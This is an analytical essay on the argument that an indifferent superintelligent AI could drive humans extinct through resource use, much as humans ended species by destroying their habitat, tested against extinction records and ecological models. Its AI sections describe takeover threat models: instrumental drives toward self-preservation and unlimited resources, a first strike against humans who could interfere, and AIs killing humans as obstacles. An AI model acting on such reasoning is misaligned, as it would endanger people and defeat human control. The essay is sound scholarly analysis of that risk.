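# Extinction without hostility: habitat destruction as a model for harm from indifferent AI

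## The argument that an AI need not hate us to displace us

The habitat-destruction model is the argument that a powerful artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction without wishing anyone harm. People have wiped out many species by clearing land, harvesting, building, and carrying animals and plants to new places, mostly without any hostility toward the species that disappeared. Some writers on AI risk think a powerful enough machine could do the same to humans by using land, energy and materials for its own purposes and leaving too little for people to survive.

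Hostility means wanting another party harmed as an end in itself. An indifferent AI has goals that give no weight, for or against, to whether humans survive, so it would have no wish to kill people and no reason of its own to keep them alive.

### The second-species argument and the objection from evolution

The habitat destruction model belongs to a wider line of thought about humans and more capable machines, usually called the "second species" argument. The name comes from *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), a report by the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work humans can.) Ngo argued that humans control the world more than any other species does because intelligence lets them coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology, and that AIs will eventually do both better. If those AIs do not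 want to obey, Ngo wrote, humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth and lose the ability to shape a worthwhile future. The report's conclusion breaks the argument into steps, including that the AIs will be autonomous agents with long-term, large-scale goals, and that those goals will by default differ from what people want.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith opens the essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* with a much shorter version of the argument. Its only premise is that AGIs would be like a second advanced species more powerful than humans, and its conclusion is "That's scary." Carlsmith likes it as an intuition pump but concedes that it is "very far from airtight logic".

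Humans could also lose control of their future without going extinct. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) drew a comparison with gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. Gorillas still exist, so dependence alone does not imply extinction. The habitat-destruction model is one attempt to supply the further argument needed.

The best-known objection, made by both the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Yann LeCun, is that an AI need not have a drive to dominate or fight, because it did not evolve. Animals have such drives because natural selection favoured ancestors that had them, whereas engineers build AI systems by other means. On this view, intelligence alone does not produce a desire for power.

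A biologist put a version of the same objection to the physicist Stephen Hawking in a public question-and-answer session on Reddit, which the physicist Max Tegmark republished as *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (2015). The biologist wrote that species compete for resources because billions of years of selection for high reproduction have made them good at taking over as much as they can, and that there is no reason to suppose an AI would be interested in reproducing at all.

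Hawking agreed that people should avoid assuming AIs will have the goals of evolved creatures, and that a designed AI can in principle have any goal. But he argued that survival and extra resources would improve an AI's chances of reaching almost any goal, so an extremely intelligent AI would probably come to seek both. He added that this "can cause problems for humans whose resources get taken away".

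So even if the objection is right about drives, it does not show that people are safe. That would follow only if serious harm required a wish to dominate, and the extinction of other species is the standard counterexample.

### The main statements of the comparison

The oldest well-known version of the argument concerns human bodies more than human habitat. In *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008), a chapter in the Oxford volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that an AI would neither hate nor love people, but that they are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else". Just before this line, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that could rearrange all the matter in the solar system using molecular nanotechnology, machinery that builds things molecule by molecule. The rearrangement would kill people unless the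 AI took its effect on living things into account when choosing it.

The phrase "habitat destruction" comes from page 97 of *Superintelligence*, where Bostrom writes that "our demise may instead result from the habitat destruction" caused by an AI's enormous building projects. Within days or weeks, these projects might cover the Earth's whole surface with solar panels, nuclear reactors, supercomputing facilities and rocket launchers.

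The word "instead" contrasts habitat destruction with the scenario Bostrom has just described, in which the AI opens with a "strike" that eliminates humans and any of their automatic systems that could oppose its plans. Habitat destruction is the alternative for an AI that is sure humans cannot interfere, a condition people leave out when they quote only the phrase about habitat destruction. Bostrom also warns readers not to fixate on the details of either scenario, which serve only as illustrations.

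Hawking's anthill, probably the most familiar image, comes from the same Reddit session, whose answers UPI (2015) reported on 8 October. A teacher of AI who argues in class that the media overblow the dangers asked whether it was naive to discount the idea of "evil AI". Hawking replied that "the real risk with AI isn't malice but competence". You probably don't step on ants out of malice, he wrote, but if you run a hydroelectric project and there is an anthill in the area you are about to flood, "too bad for the ants". The passage reappears nearly word for word in later writing by Hawking that the World Economic Forum excerpted in *These were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens* (2018).

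Ilya Sutskever, one of the leading scientists behind ChatGPT, said that humans love animals, but that when building a highway between two cities, "we are not asking the animals for permission". Sutskever thought truly autonomous AGIs would by default treat people the same way, and that it was pretty likely that solar panels and data centres would cover the entire surface of the Earth. The remarks come from conversations with the film-maker Tonje Hessen Schei for the documentary *iHuman*. The Guardian released the footage in November 2023, but a description of the film reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation dates the conversations to between 2016 and 2019.

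In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (*TIME*, 25 April 2023), Tegmark wrote that humans drove the West African black rhino extinct because they were smarter than the rhinos and had different goals for "their habitats and horns", not because they hated rhinos. He argued that humans might likewise go extinct as a "banal side effect" that they could predict no better than the rhinos could. One of his examples, which the essay treats as less likely, is an AI that removes oxygen from the atmosphere to slow the corrosion of metal.

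Writers tend to use these images interchangeably, though they illustrate different things. Flooding an anthill destroys one colony, and a highway usually kills some animals and spares the rest, so neither is an extinction. The rhino is the only animal example in which a whole kind of animal vanished, and Tegmark names horns as well as habitat in that case. A poacher kills a rhino to get its horn, which makes it a poor match for the anthill, where the ants are merely in the way.

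Sutskever's version also differs on motive. The road-builders like animals but care more about the road, so the example shows how little protection a weak preference may give. It is less informative about what happens when there is no preference at all.

### The argument in five premises

Put together, the statements support an argument of roughly this form:

1. Humans have ended other species without hostility towards them.
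2. Large-scale use of resources was enough to do it.
3. Advanced AI may use resources on a larger scale than humans do.
4. It may give human survival no weight.
5. Nobody will be able to stop it.

Therefore humans may die as a side effect of what the AI does.

Premises 1 and 2 are claims about the past that biologists can check, while the other three are forecasts. Premise 2 needs the more careful check, because hunting and introduced predators also caused many recorded extinctions.

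*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, reduces the central argument of Bostrom's book to three premises: a superintelligent system could bring any resources on Earth under its control, its intelligence would not determine its final goals, and it would probably seek as many physical resources as possible whatever those goals were. These correspond closely to premises 5, 4 and 3, respectively, but nothing in the map corresponds to premises 1 and 2. Bostrom's argument therefore does not depend on the extinction record, which serves mainly to show that harm of this kind has happened before.

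The main support for premise 4 is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the idea that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A superintelligence might care about human welfare, but it might just as well care only about calculating the digits of pi, and the pi-calculator would be technically easier to build. Even some critics accept a good part of this. In a point-by-point reply to a list of Yudkowsky's claims, the economist Bryan Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", though he found the rest of that point too full of jargon to judge. The thesis establishes only that indifference is possible. How likely it is depends on how developers train the systems.

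Premise 5 is the most open to challenge. In a review quoted in the reading guide *Superintelligence 8*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis disputed the inference from intelligence to power. Bostrom points out that a comparatively small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans spectacular physical power. Davis answered that the much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. Bostrom also expects a superintelligence to compare to a human as a human does to a mouse, and Davis asked what would follow if the comparison were more like that of an elephant to a mouse. If Davis is right, an AI could be far more intelligent than people and still be unable to do as it liked with the planet.

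The argument also needs a premise beyond these five, that the AI's projects would reach a scale humans cannot survive. Resource use has ended species of birds and frogs, but that does not show that any likely amount would end humans, who live almost everywhere and can build shelter, move and fight back.

With that step included, the chance of the outcome is the product of four numbers: the chance that an AI expands its resource use on this scale, the chance that it is indifferent given that it does, the chance that nobody can stop it given both, and the chance that humans then die. Someone who puts each at one half gets about 6 per cent, while putting each at nine tenths gives about 66 per cent. These figures are only illustrations, but they show how two people can find every step plausible and still disagree greatly about the conclusion.

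### Why almost any goal makes resources useful

Premise 3 rests on what Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. The thesis is that some instrumental goals help with so many final goals, in so many situations, that a broad range of intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom lists self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

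One argument is that even an AI with a modest goal would have an incentive to acquire resources. With mature technology, it could turn time, space, matter and energy into nearly anything. It could run its own computations faster and for longer, or build backups and defences. An AI that cared only about what happens in one small region of space could still use outside resources to calculate better ways of arranging that region, and then to fortify it. As technology makes each further acquisition easier, even a tiny gain can be worth the effort.

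A simple inequality shows where humans enter this calculation. Suppose an AI is deciding whether to take some resource, such as the farmland around a city. Let V be what the land adds to its goal, C the cost of taking it, H the harm to the people who depend on it, and w the weight the AI's goal gives to that harm. It takes the land when

V > C + wH.

The harm counts against the plan if the AI cares about people (w is positive) and in the plan's favour if the AI is hostile (w is negative). If the AI is indifferent, w is zero and H does not affect the decision, however large it is. People then matter only so far as they affect V or C, for instance by making the land harder to seize.

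This also answers the common objection that an AI would leave people alone because the rest of the solar system holds far more energy than the Earth's living things. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares, who works with Yudkowsky on AI risk, argues that an AI can harvest both the sun and the biosphere, and that the biosphere is worth taking whenever it yields more energy than harvesting it uses.

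Bostrom limits the thesis in ways that shorter versions often omit. Acquiring more resources may not be worth the effort for an agent that cannot easily gather and use them, or for one that arrives after others have taken them. Bostrom also says that people do not yet fully understand the strategic considerations that arise when several powerful agents exist. The strong form of the conclusion, that a very wide range of goals leads to unlimited acquisition, applies to a superintelligence with no serious rivals. Premise 3 therefore relies on premise 5, because the clearest reason to expect unlimited expansion assumes an AI that nobody can stop.

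### A weak claim and a strong claim

Separating two claims that the analogies conflate makes much of the disagreement clearer. The weak claim is that one party can destroy another without wanting to harm it. The strong claim is that an indifferent AI's resource use would be enough to end humanity if its industry expanded far enough, even if the AI never attacked and had no further motive.

A single well-documented extinction without hostility is enough to prove the weak claim. It is also enough to answer the objection from Pinker and LeCun, which infers "no danger" from "no drive to dominate". But it only removes one reason for thinking people are safe, and doesn't show how much danger they are in. The anthill and highway images illustrate this limited point well, but writers who use them sometimes proceed as though the images had also established the strong claim.

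Soares does defend the strong claim, arguing that if an AI surrounded the sun with energy collectors, the Earth would freeze whether or not the AI had any interest in the people on it. But Soares also gives another reason to expect death. A humanity that has built one superintelligence could build another, and the second might threaten the first, so disassembling humans would be easier than guarding against them. An AI acting on that reason would kill people deliberately, as an obstacle, rather than as a side effect of construction. It would still not be hostile in the sense used here, but the deaths would resemble the strike in Bostrom's scenario more than the flooded anthill.

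In a comment on the same essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepts that AIs developing as fast as they could would wreck the human habitat and incidentally kill many people. But he thinks three other outcomes are each more likely than death through complete indifference. AIs at war with each other might grab resources from humans to win. Comparatively weak AIs might kill people while taking power. AIs might also have preferences that are incompatible with human survival, such as wanting to turn the Earth in particular into a giant data centre. Christiano's main complaint is that the essay does not address whether an AI would care about humans even slightly.

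Soares replied that the essay was answering the narrower question of why an utterly indifferent AI would kill people. Soares acknowledged that this point alone does not establish that humanity will probably die from AI. That conclusion also requires the claim that AIs are unlikely to care about people at all, which Soares believes and Christiano does not.

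## What has driven species extinct

Biologists' records are good enough to check the premise that humans have driven other species extinct without hostility. Habitat loss is the main danger to species now alive, but biologists more often attribute past extinctions to rats, goats, snails and other animals that people carried to new places. This contradicts the common belief that most extinct species died out because people took their habitat.

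### Extinctions since 1500

The main source is the Red List of Threatened Species, which the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) compiles with the help of hundreds of volunteer experts. The experts assign each species a risk category, and they count it as extinct only when there is no reasonable doubt that its last member has died. They also list the causes that contributed to each extinction. The list covers extinctions since 1500.

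The 2017 edition listed 935 species as extinct or surviving only in captivity, 782 of them animals and 153 plants. Assessors named introduced species as a driver for 33.4 per cent of the animals, and hunting and harvesting for 18.8 per cent. The figures for plants were closer together, at 25.5 per cent for introduced species, 23.5 per cent for harvesting and 19.6 per cent for agriculture.

These shares overlap because a species can have several drivers. When assessors listed an introduced species as a cause, they listed one other cause on average, most often harvesting or agriculture. But in 126 of the 300 cases, the introduced species was the only cause they listed.

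Assessors listed no driver for 461 of the 935 species, almost half. Excluding these raises the share of extinctions involving introduced species to 63 per cent. That figure would hold for the whole record only if the unexplained extinctions had the same mix of causes as the explained ones, and nobody knows whether they did.

A stricter reading of the assessors' notes attributes fewer extinctions to introduced species. Peh and Bird (2026), in *The Link Between Invasive Alien Species and Extinction*, reviewed 981 extinctions in the 2023 edition and separated cases where introduced species were a confirmed or highly likely cause from those where assessors were less sure. Introduced species were the only cause of 9 per cent of the extinctions and one of several causes of another 13 per cent. In about 13 per cent more, their role was only likely or possible. Peh and Bird describe the remaining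 66 per cent as unrelated to introduced species, which is too strong because that group includes every extinction for which assessors listed no cause.

Peh and Bird recount an earlier disagreement of this kind. One pair of researchers linked introduced species to 2 per cent of extinctions, and another pair re-examined the same data species by species and got 25 per cent. Peh and Bird also say that the cause is known for only about a quarter of extinctions. The 2017 edition lists a driver for about half, so many of those drivers are probably informed guesses.

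The ranking also depends on how IUCN sorts threats. It has a heading for invasive and other problematic species but no single heading for habitat loss. Clearing land for farms comes under agriculture, while altering rivers or the pattern of fires comes under changes to natural systems. Logging, which destroys habitat, shares a heading with hunting. All the forms of habitat loss together would therefore affect more species than agriculture alone, but adding up the percentages would not give the total, because one species may appear under several headings.

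The 2017 figures show that introduced species and harvesting were at least major causes of extinction, and that land clearing alone does not explain the recorded extinctions. They do not show that habitat loss was a minor cause.

### Islands, continents and present threats

The main cause of extinction has differed between islands and continents. Kristen Saban and John Wiens of the University of Arizona analysed 912 species of plants and animals that died out over the past 500 years. On islands, the most common cause was introduced species, according to the university's summary, *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows* (Stolte, 2025). Rats, pigs and goats ate or outcompeted animals and plants that had evolved without them. On continents, the most important cause was habitat loss.

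Nearly two-thirds of the 912 extinct species lived only on islands, according to Mongabay, an environmental news site, and the Hawaiian archipelago accounted for almost a quarter of the island losses. Yet only about a fifth of plant and animal species are unique to islands, an estimate that Wiens and Saban (2025) use in a companion paper, *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated*. By those figures, an island species has been roughly eight times as likely to die out as a mainland one. Three-quarters of the continental losses were in rivers and lakes.

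The typical species recorded as extinct was a snail, bird or other animal that had a small range and could not move elsewhere. Humans, by contrast, live across most of the world's land and can move to new places.

Saban and Wiens found that extinctions from habitat loss have increased over time, while those from overharvesting and introduced species have declined. The overall rate of extinction in plants, arthropods and land vertebrates peaked about a century ago and has fallen since. Wiens thinks this fall is partly due to conservation work.

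Saban and Wiens compared past extinctions with the present status of about 163,000 species and found that the number of species a group had lost was a weak predictor of its current risk. Most extinct species were island molluscs and vertebrates wiped out by introduced species, whereas most threatened species live on the mainland and face habitat destruction.

The common belief that habitat loss is the main cause of extinction probably comes from data on threatened species. An early and much-cited survey that Peh and Bird describe found that habitat loss affected 85 per cent of threatened species and introduced species 49 per cent. Those species are still alive, so the figures don't show what caused past extinctions. They may still be a good guide to future ones, since a species can survive for a long time after losing most of its habitat.

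Infobae's *Ya son casi 50.000 las especies amenazadas en la Lista Roja* (2026) reports that by July 2026 IUCN had assessed 175,909 species and had just confirmed the extinction of five marsupials. Another update on 3 December took the number of assessed tree species past 50,000, according to BGCI's *Over 50,000 trees published on the IUCN Red List* (2026).

The number of threatened species has risen from 40,084 in 2021 to 50,633, and a Serbian news report, *Broj vrsta kojima preti izumiranje porastao za 10.000 za pet godina* (2026), lists the loss of natural habitat among the main causes. The increase is less alarming than it looks because IUCN has assessed many more species since 2021, and the share of assessed species that are threatened remains about 28 per cent.

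Some groups are much worse off than that average. In the first global assessment of freshwater molluscs, IUCN found 44 per cent of them threatened, with water extraction and drought as major causes (Nitnaware 2026, *44% of freshwater molluscs are threatened with extinction*). Water extraction is about the closest recorded example of the process that AI writers have in mind. People pump water for farms and towns, and the mussels and snails in the stream lose the water they live in.

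### Extinctions missing from the list

The Red List leaves out most of the species that humans have driven extinct. Assessors have examined nearly every bird and mammal but only a small fraction of invertebrates. By 2020 they had covered 5.6 per cent of the roughly 2.14 million described animal and plant species. They are also slow to declare a species extinct, because doing so mistakenly can end the funding and legal protection that might have saved it.

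Among molluscs, the gap between listed and actual extinctions may be large. In 2020, the IUCN listed 299 mollusc species as extinct. Cowie, Bouchet and Fontaine (2022), in *The Sixth Mass Extinction*, count 638, a figure they and other specialists reached by consulting experts and searching survey records. They count another 380 as possibly extinct. Snails are useful for this work because their shells last. On Rurutu, an island in French Polynesia, biologists searched the remaining patches of native vegetation for 19 land snail species unique to the island and found only empty shells.

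Cowie and colleagues then extrapolated from a random sample of 200 land snail species from around the world. Expert assessments of the sample implied that 10 to 17 per cent of all land snail species may have died out. If other invertebrates on land and in fresh water have died out at a similar rate, and losses at sea are negligible, then about 7.5 to 13 per cent of all known species have disappeared since 1500. That would be 150,000 to 260,000 species, compared with the 882 listed as extinct on the Red List at the time.

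Cowie and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption about other invertebrates is bold. Land snails often live on a single island or limestone outcrop, while many insects can fly and have wider ranges. Wiens and Saban cast doubt on such a high figure by pointing out that, among the genera (groups of closely related species) that IUCN has assessed, extinction is much rarer in arthropods (0.32 per cent) than in molluscs (0.77 per cent). The snail sample is strong evidence that the official count is far too low, but the global figure depends heavily on how typical snails are.

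The list also begins too late to include some of the worst losses. At least 351 mammal species have died out in the past 126,000 years, only 80 of them since 1500, according to *The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity*. The rest include mammoths, ground sloths and many of the other very large animals known as megafauna.

Humans spread out of Africa and across the other continents during the same period, and researchers have argued for decades over whether people or a changing climate killed these animals. According to Cowie and colleagues, the present consensus is that both did, with humans generally the more important cause. The balance varies by region, and in Australia, Eurasia and North America the two causes may have worked together. Hunting is the leading explanation for how humans contributed. Very large mammals breed slowly, so hunters could have killed them faster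 than they reproduced by taking a few animals a year from each herd. People also burned vegetation and changed landscapes, so it is hard to say how much of the damage hunting alone caused.

The settlement of the Pacific had similar effects on birds. Habitat destruction and predation wiped out roughly half of Hawaii's bird species in the 500 years before Europeans arrived in 1778. None of these lost species appears on the Red List. Across the tropical Pacific, one estimate puts the loss at more than 2,000 bird species, though that may be too high.

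Adding the missing extinctions greatly increases the number of species that humans have driven extinct, but it does not make habitat loss the dominant cause. The Ice Age mammals mostly increase the count attributed to hunting, and the island birds and snails come from places where introduced predators and land clearing did damage together.

### Four routes to extinction

For the comparison with AI, what people were trying to do when a species disappeared matters more than IUCN's headings. Grouped this way, there are four kinds of cause: people took the species' habitat, harvested the species, introduced something that harmed it, or set out to get rid of it.

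The Xerces blue, a small butterfly that lived on the coastal dunes of San Francisco, is a clear case of extinction through habitat destruction. As the city spread, builders covered the dunes with streets and houses, and by the early 1940s the butterfly was gone. The builders wanted the land and were indifferent to the butterfly, which makes this the real extinction that best fits Hawking's anthill analogy.

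Harvesting works differently, because the species is itself the resource. Steller's sea cow was a huge, slow North Pacific relative of the manatee. Fur hunters killed it for meat, and it had died out by 1768, less than thirty years after European sailors first described it. According to its Red List entry, hunters also contributed to its extinction indirectly, by killing so many sea otters for their fur that sea urchins, which otters eat, multiplied and stripped away much of the kelp the sea cows ate.

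People who harvest an animal have a reason to want more of it, but that did not save the sea cow. Each crew gained from the animals it killed and could not stop other crews from killing the ones it spared. Yudkowsky's line that an AI could use our atoms for something else also describes harm to a victim that is itself the resource. Tegmark's rhino example fits too, insofar as rhinos were killed for their horns.

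The rosy wolfsnail is an example of a harmful introduced species. People released this predatory snail on several Pacific islands to kill another introduced species, the giant African land snail, which was damaging crops. The wolfsnail attacked the native snails instead, and Peh and Bird report that it wiped out 51 species of one family, the Partulidae, in less than ten years.

Extinctions like these are a poor match for habitat destruction because a few animals in the wrong place were enough to cause them, with little use of land, energy or material. The nearest parallel would be an AI that releases an organism or a chemical for some limited purpose and either fails to foresee what else it will kill or does not care. That danger is possible, but it is quite different from an AI covering the Earth in solar panels.

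Of the causes of extinction, deliberate extermination is the most likely to involve hostility. The thylacine was a striped marsupial predator, about the size of a large dog, whose last population lived in Tasmania. Sheep farmers blamed it for killing their animals, and from 1888 to 1909 the Tasmanian government paid more than 2,000 bounties for killing thylacines. The last known thylacine died in a Hobart zoo in 1936. Disease, wild dogs and habitat loss may also have contributed to the extinction.

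Even here, hostility in the strict sense is hard to find. Some farmers no doubt hated thylacines, but the government paid the bounty to protect sheep, and would have had no reason to pay it if fences had been a cheaper way to protect them. Thylacines were killed because they were an obstacle, like the people in Bostrom's "strike" scenario.

No one appears to have counted how many extinctions were deliberate, but the IUCN Red List provides a rough upper limit. IUCN groups the killing of unwanted animals with hunting and harvesting, and this category applied to 18.8 per cent of the extinct animals in the 2017 edition. Deliberate extermination was therefore a listed driver for at most that share, and probably for far fewer, because the category also includes animals hunted for food, fur or feathers.

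At the other extreme, people have driven species extinct while trying to do good. Cowie and colleagues mention a louse that lived only on the little spotted kiwi, a flightless bird from New Zealand. To protect the kiwi, conservationists moved it to predator-free islands, apparently without any thought for the louse, which died out.

The evidence easily supports Premise 1. Humans have driven hundreds of species extinct by the strictest count, and perhaps many thousands by a looser one. Hostility explains very few of those losses, if any. This holds whichever cause was the most important, because none of the leading candidates requires hostility.

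Premise 2, that large-scale resource use was enough to drive species extinct, holds less generally. It is true of the Xerces blue and many freshwater species, and may become true of a large share of the species now threatened, but it fits most island extinctions badly. Counting those as resource use because the rats arrived on ships that came for trade and settlement would make "resource use" mean little more than "human activity". The premise would then no longer support the picture of an industry that grows until nothing else has room to live.

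### What the record implies as a base rate

Some writers want to use the extinction record to estimate the danger from AI as well as to illustrate it. If humans are the closest precedent for a more capable newcomer, the share of species they have driven extinct might serve as a starting estimate. Forecasters call this a base rate, meaning how often an outcome occurred in a set of similar past cases, known as a reference class.

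In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), the economist Zach Freitas-Groff compared the risk from AI that is more capable than humans with several reference classes, including asteroids and other known threats, earlier inventions and product defects. He gave most weight to the emergence of a species much more intelligent than those around it. The estimates of the chance that such a species drives a given other species extinct within fifty years range from zero to 67 per cent, with an arithmetic mean of 6.69 per cent and a geometric mean of 0.52 per cent.

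About half of all megafauna species, and about 67 per cent of megafauna genera, died out after humans arrived. Based on the current status of each living mammal species, Freitas-Groff projects that 15.9 per cent will be extinct within a century.

He then asks how unusual humans are. Other great apes are intelligent too, and as far as he knows none of them has driven another species extinct. If the reference class is all great apes, averaging the human figure of 50 per cent with zeros for the other seven species gives 6.25 per cent. If the class is all primates, averaging over about 450 species gives 0.11 per cent.

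He also includes introduced mammals because they bring new abilities to a place, even if they are not especially clever. Each additional mammal predator on an island raises a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.58 percentage points. Additional plant-eating mammals have no measurable effect.

Some of these figures cover tens of thousands of years, so the last step is to convert them into a fifty-year risk. Freitas-Groff gives equal weight to two assumptions. The first is that AI changes the world no faster than a new species would. Fifty years is then too short for AI to cause extinctions on the scale humans have, so the risk is zero. The second is that the pace of change depends on how much computation the newcomer performs. An AI could then fit the equivalent of human history into fifty years, so the full figure applies.

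The two averages differ so much because they treat extreme values differently. For example, the arithmetic mean of just two of the estimates, 50 per cent for humans alone and 0.11 per cent for the average primate, is about 25 per cent, because the larger number dominates. Freitas-Groff's geometric mean, which multiplies the odds and takes the root, gives about 3 per cent. Neither method is wrong, but when the choice of average changes the answer by a factor of more than ten, the inputs disagree too much for any single summary to be very reliable.

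The table sets some of his figures beside two others from the extinction record.

| Comparison | Share of species lost | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Megafauna after humans arrived | 50% | Freitas-Groff |
| The same, averaged over 8 great apes | 6.25% | Freitas-Groff |
| The same, averaged over 450 primates | 0.11% | Freitas-Groff |
| Living mammals, projected over a century | 15.9% | Freitas-Groff |
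| All assessed species since 1500 | 0.6% | Wiens and Saban |
| All known species since 1500, including unlisted losses | 7.5–13% | Cowie and colleagues |

The 0.6 per cent comes from dividing the 989 extinctions that Wiens and Saban took from the Red List by the 163,022 species that IUCN had assessed.

The biggest choice is whether to divide by the other apes. One reason to divide is that greater intelligence has usually not given one species power over another. Freitas-Groff cites Carlsmith's remark that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled what happened to mice. A reason not to divide is that the AI people worry about would surpass humans by a wide margin and could build its own technology. If that is the AI under discussion, gorillas and lemurs are not relevant precedents, and dividing by 450 would mostly reflect the number of monkey species.

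The analogy also depends on which species stand in for humanity. Like humans, megafauna were large and bred slowly, and many of them lived across whole continents, but they could not work out what was happening to them or organise a response. The average assessed species is an even worse stand-in, because it is more likely to be a plant or a fish than anything that resembles a person.

Freitas-Groff acknowledges that disease, predation and overharvesting may have no counterpart with AI. He sets the difference aside because he sees them all as cases of a species expanding into an ecosystem "without regard to neighboring species". Grouping the causes this way is reasonable for a rough estimate of danger from any cause, but it makes it hard to get a base rate for habitat destruction in particular, because the highest figures come from the Ice Age, when hunting probably caused much of the loss.

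Freitas-Groff calls the work rough and leans slightly towards thinking the species figures are too low, though he has no strong view. He thinks an AI's absolute level of intelligence may matter as well as its lead over humans. He also notes that people may get to design the AI, whereas animals had no part in designing humans. Combining all his reference classes gives average estimates of between 0.03 and 4 per cent for the chance of human extinction caused by AI by 2070. He writes that giving more weight to what humans did to animals should make one more worried.

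A deeper difficulty is that the human record contains only one intelligent newcomer. The loss of half of the megafauna species measures how much damage that newcomer did. It does not show that intelligent newcomers in general have a 50 per cent chance of wiping out their neighbours. Applying the figure to AI requires assuming that AI would be to humans what humans were to mammoths, and the two sides disagree mostly about whether it would.

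## How losing its habitat ends a species

Clearing land seldom kills every member of a species. Species driven extinct by habitat loss usually die out later, in the patches that remain, and nobody has to kill the last animal or even know that it exists.

### From less land to the last animal

*Evidence for a possible extinction debt in Swiss wetland specialist plants* describes how habitat loss usually proceeds. Farms, roads or houses take part of the habitat and cut the rest into smaller patches, farther apart. Each patch then holds fewer individuals, and fewer animals, seeds or pollen grains travel between patches. When the population in one patch dies out, newcomers are less likely to replace it.

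Small populations can die out through bad luck alone. If each survivor is equally likely to be male or female, the chance that all of them are the same sex is 1 in 512 for ten animals but 1 in 8 for four. A storm or a bad breeding season can also wipe out a population of a few dozen, while a population of thousands would survive it.

Inbreeding shrinks a small population further. Most possible mates are relatives, so more of the young inherit the same harmful gene from both parents, and fewer survive. The population gets smaller, which leads to more inbreeding. Small populations also lose genetic variation faster. In the standard genetic model, a population of N breeding adults loses about 1/(2N) of its variation each generation, which is 5 per cent for ten adults and 0.1 per cent for 500.

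For these reasons, rarity predicts extinction better than anything else, both on small islands and worldwide, according to *The rate of species extinction in declining or fragmented ecological communities*. Rare species therefore tend to disappear from a fragment first, while common ones last until a run of bad years makes them rare too.

### How many species go when the area shrinks

Ecologists have known for a long time that larger areas hold more species. They usually describe the pattern with the equation

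S = cA^z,

where S is the number of species, A is the area, c is a constant for the region and type of organism, and z measures how quickly the number of species rises with area. *Improving extinction projections across scales and habitats using the countryside species-area relationship* gives the formula that follows for habitat loss. If people convert an area a, the share of species that eventually disappears is

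1 − ((A − a)/A)^z.

Suppose z is 0.25, a common choice, and people destroy 90 per cent of the habitat. The share of species that remains is 0.1^0.25, or 0.56, so about 44 per cent disappear. The first losses of land cost few species, and the last ones cost many:

| Habitat destroyed | Species eventually lost (z = 0.25) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16% |
| 75% | 29% |
| 90% | 44% |
| 99% | 68% |

The predicted loss depends heavily on z. *Economic factors underlying biodiversity loss* uses 0.25 for tropical rainforest birds but cites a range of 0.2 to 0.8 for birds, ants and plants. Destroying 90 per cent of the habitat would remove 37 per cent of the species if z is 0.2 and 84 per cent if it is 0.8.

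In *Species–area relationships always overestimate extinction rates from habitat loss* (2011), Fangliang He and Stephen Hubbell argued that reading the species–area curve backwards predicts too many extinctions. A surveyor searching a growing area records a species on finding its first member, but clearing land eliminates the species only when the clearing reaches its last member, which usually takes a larger area. The paper proposed instead counting the species that live only inside the cleared area.

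One reply is that the number of species lost depends on where the clearing happens. *On the decline of biodiversity due to area loss* (Keil, Storch and Jetz, 2015) compared different patterns of habitat loss for three groups of organisms on four continents. The fewest species disappeared when habitat was lost at random, more when destruction spread outwards from the centre, and the most when it moved inwards from the edge. Destruction from the edge leaves one compact block, much like the block a surveyor would search, so the species-area curve suits this case well. Species loss was then almost proportional to area loss, far worse than the 16 per cent in the table for losing half the habitat.

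Another reply is that He and Hubbell's count includes only the species that vanish as soon as the land is cleared. *Species–area relationships and biodiversity loss in fragmented landscapes* distinguishes these from the species that die out afterwards. In their count, a species with a dozen survivors in the last wood counts as saved, even if it has no long-term prospects.

Fangliang He and Stephen Hubbell were right that the usual calculation is a poor guide to immediate losses, but this does not show that its estimate of eventual losses is too high. The calculation also assumes that no species can live on converted land, though some do well on farms. The 44 per cent is best treated as a rough estimate.

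### A species can die out with habitat to spare

The species-area relation gives the number of species lost but does not show why a particular species disappears. Ecologists explain that with a model Richard Levins introduced in 1969, to which others later added a term for habitat destruction.

Imagine a landscape of many equal patches, each either occupied by the species or empty. Let p be the fraction of all patches that the species occupies and D the fraction that people have destroyed. The colonisation rate c (not the c in the species-area equation) measures how fast occupied patches send out settlers, and e is the rate at which local populations die out. Then

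dp/dt = cp(1 − D − p) − ep.

The first term is the rate of new settlement. Settlers come from occupied patches and succeed only if they land on a patch that is intact and empty. Such patches make up a fraction 1 − D − p of the total. The second term is the rate at which occupied patches become empty.

The population is steady when the two terms are equal. Dividing both by p gives c(1 − D − p) = e, so

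p = 1 − D − e/c.

In a simple model of a species living in scattered patches of habitat, the share of patches it occupies falls to zero when D = 1 − e/c, where D is the fraction of habitat destroyed, e is the rate at which local populations die out, and c is the rate at which the species colonizes new patches. Beyond that threshold, local populations die out faster than survivors can start new ones, and the species disappears everywhere.

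If e/c = 0.3, the species occupies 70 per cent of the patches before any destruction. If people destroy 60 per cent of the patches, it survives in 10 per cent of the original patches. If they destroy 70 per cent, it dies out, even though the remaining 30 per cent is still good habitat. The patches that were empty at the start helped keep the species going because they gave settlers somewhere to go.

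A species cannot persist, even in an untouched landscape, if its local extinction rate (e) exceeds its colonisation rate (c). *Predicted Disappearance of Cephalantheropsis obcordata in Luofu Mountain* applied the original Levins model to an orchid in southern China and found that e exceeded c, so the model predicts that the orchid will disappear even if no more habitat is cleared.

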